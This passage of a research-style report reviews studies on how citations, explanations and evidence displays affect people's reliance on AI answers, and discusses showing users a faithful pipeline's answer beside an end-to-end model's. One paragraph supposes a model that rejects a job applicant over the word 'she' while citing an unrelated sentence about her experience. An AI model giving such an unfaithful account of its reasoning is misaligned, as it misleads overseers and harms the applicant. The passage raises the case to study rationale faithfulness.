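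*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern. This Google DeepMind study was by a different team from the one behind FRESH. People checked sentences written by Gemini, with help from an AI fact-checker. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. Seeing only its search results and quoted evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences it had judged correctly. On sentences it had misjudged, accuracy was 61.5% without the evidence and 64.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

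Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts raised people's accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Paying a bonus for accuracy didn't fix this. The benefit of showing evidence alone disappeared in a later round, when the raters had more practice.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard questions with two possible answers, along with an AI's answer that was wrong half the time. These are the percentages of cases in which people gave the same answer as the AI:

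| What came with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Links to sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Links reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points, even though 189 of the 308 people never opened one. The linked pages were real and mostly accurate, so this result may not hold for worse sources.

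The best choice depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment, people with links alone got 52.6% of the questions right, compared with 51.5% for those who also had an explanation. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would get 69.2% right with links alone and 74.2% with both. Having both is better once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. But people with both would also accept more of the AI's remaining errors, which could outweigh the gain in medicine or law.

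### Why an inadequate rationale can be useful

For the question about initiating legislation, the honest student selected the sentence about censuring the Commission. Readers can see that this sentence doesn't settle the question. Since the student's answering step received nothing else from the passage, they can also tell that the answer must have come from a guess or from the student's memory. The rationale is faithful but insufficient, so readers can take it as a good warning not to rely on the answer.

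The same sentence would be harder to interpret if an end-to-end model had cited it. The model might have based its answer on the right sentence but cited the wrong one, so the answer could still be well founded.

A plausible but unfaithful citation causes the opposite problem. In the earlier job-application example, the model could reject the applicant because of the word "she" but cite a sentence about her two years of experience. A checker confirms that the sentence is in the application and that the job requires five years, and accepts the citation even though it had nothing to do with the decision. This matters less for simple facts, because if a reliable source says that Berlin is the capital of Germany, the answer is right wherever the model got it. It matters much more when someone wants to know the reason for a decision, or when the text contains evidence for both sides.

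People also have to notice when evidence is inadequate. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil appeared alongside populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. The contradictions seem to have made people less likely to accept the wrong answer, but most still did. With only three such questions, other differences between the questions could explain part of the gap.

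Many people don't look at the evidence. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot anything they liked. Those who got citations checked them for only 9.77% of the answers, even though hovering the mouse over a citation counted as a check. Citations increased trust even when the links were picked at random from other people's questions, though relevant links increased it more.

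*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), a larger experiment with 4,927 Americans, found that links increased trust in AI search results whether or not the links were valid. Both studies measured how much people said they trusted the answers, not whether they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Less trust, but the same behaviour

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built an interface to make missing evidence easier to see. It splits an AI's answer into separate claims and matches them with claims and evidence in the source papers. It then marks which of the answer's claims have no support and which of the papers' claims the answer left out.

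In a study of PaperTrail, 26 NASA researchers each edited two AI-written drafts about papers on Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with an ordinary interface that linked sentences to the source text. On average, they trusted the AI less with PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7) than with the ordinary interface (4.22), but they left about as much of the draft unchanged. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the ordinary interface.

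Participants found PaperTrail harder to use, and many said they were short of time, since they were advised to spend about 20 minutes on each draft. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The editing score also measures how much people changed the draft, not whether they fixed its errors, so someone who corrected only two false numbers would still score close to 1.

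### Should users see that the two systems disagree?

No published experiment seems to have shown people a pipeline's answer alongside a different answer from an end-to-end model. The honest student's results on QuoRef suggest how much showing both could help. When the pipeline and the end-to-end model disagree, the end-to-end model is right far more often. A user who always chose the better answer would raise accuracy from the end-to-end model's 80.4% to about 83%. A user who chose at random would lower it to about 74%.

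Presenting the two answers as equals is therefore risky unless people check the passage. They might also find a correct answer there that both systems missed. Showing only the end-to-end model's answer, with a warning, would avoid suggesting a worse one, but more than half of the warnings would appear on correct answers.

The closest evidence comes from experiments in which one AI system presented two answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for questions on which the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. But seeing a second answer did little to help people overrule the model. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right and by only 5.3 points, which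 could be due to chance, on those it had got wrong.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested a debate-like format, showing people one AI-generated argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. People got 64.9% right, compared with 67.3% without help and 73.3% with search results and evidence alone. The debate didn't make people accept more of the AI's errors, but it didn't help when the AI was right either. The researchers suggest that people may have ignored it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) had also proposed showing arguments for and against a claim. According to Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, earlier research found that such explanations make people rely less on an AI when it is wrong, but also when it is right.

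A real disagreement between a pipeline and an end-to-end model might be more useful than these artificial ones, because neither system has to generate an argument for an answer it didn't give. But warning people about the disagreement could also make them doubt everything. Li and Aral found that people trusted search results less when highlighting showed how certain the AI was, even when some of the highlighting marked high confidence.

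The results for plain evidence suggest showing users both answers, with the pipeline's selected sentence highlighted in the passage and no arguments for either answer. In the earlier example, a user who asked for the name of Fran's son would see "Fred" from the end-to-end model and "Scrooge" from the pipeline. According to the highlighted sentence, Fran is the mother of Scrooge's nephew, so the user could immediately rule out "Scrooge" but would have to read more of the passage to confirm "Fred".
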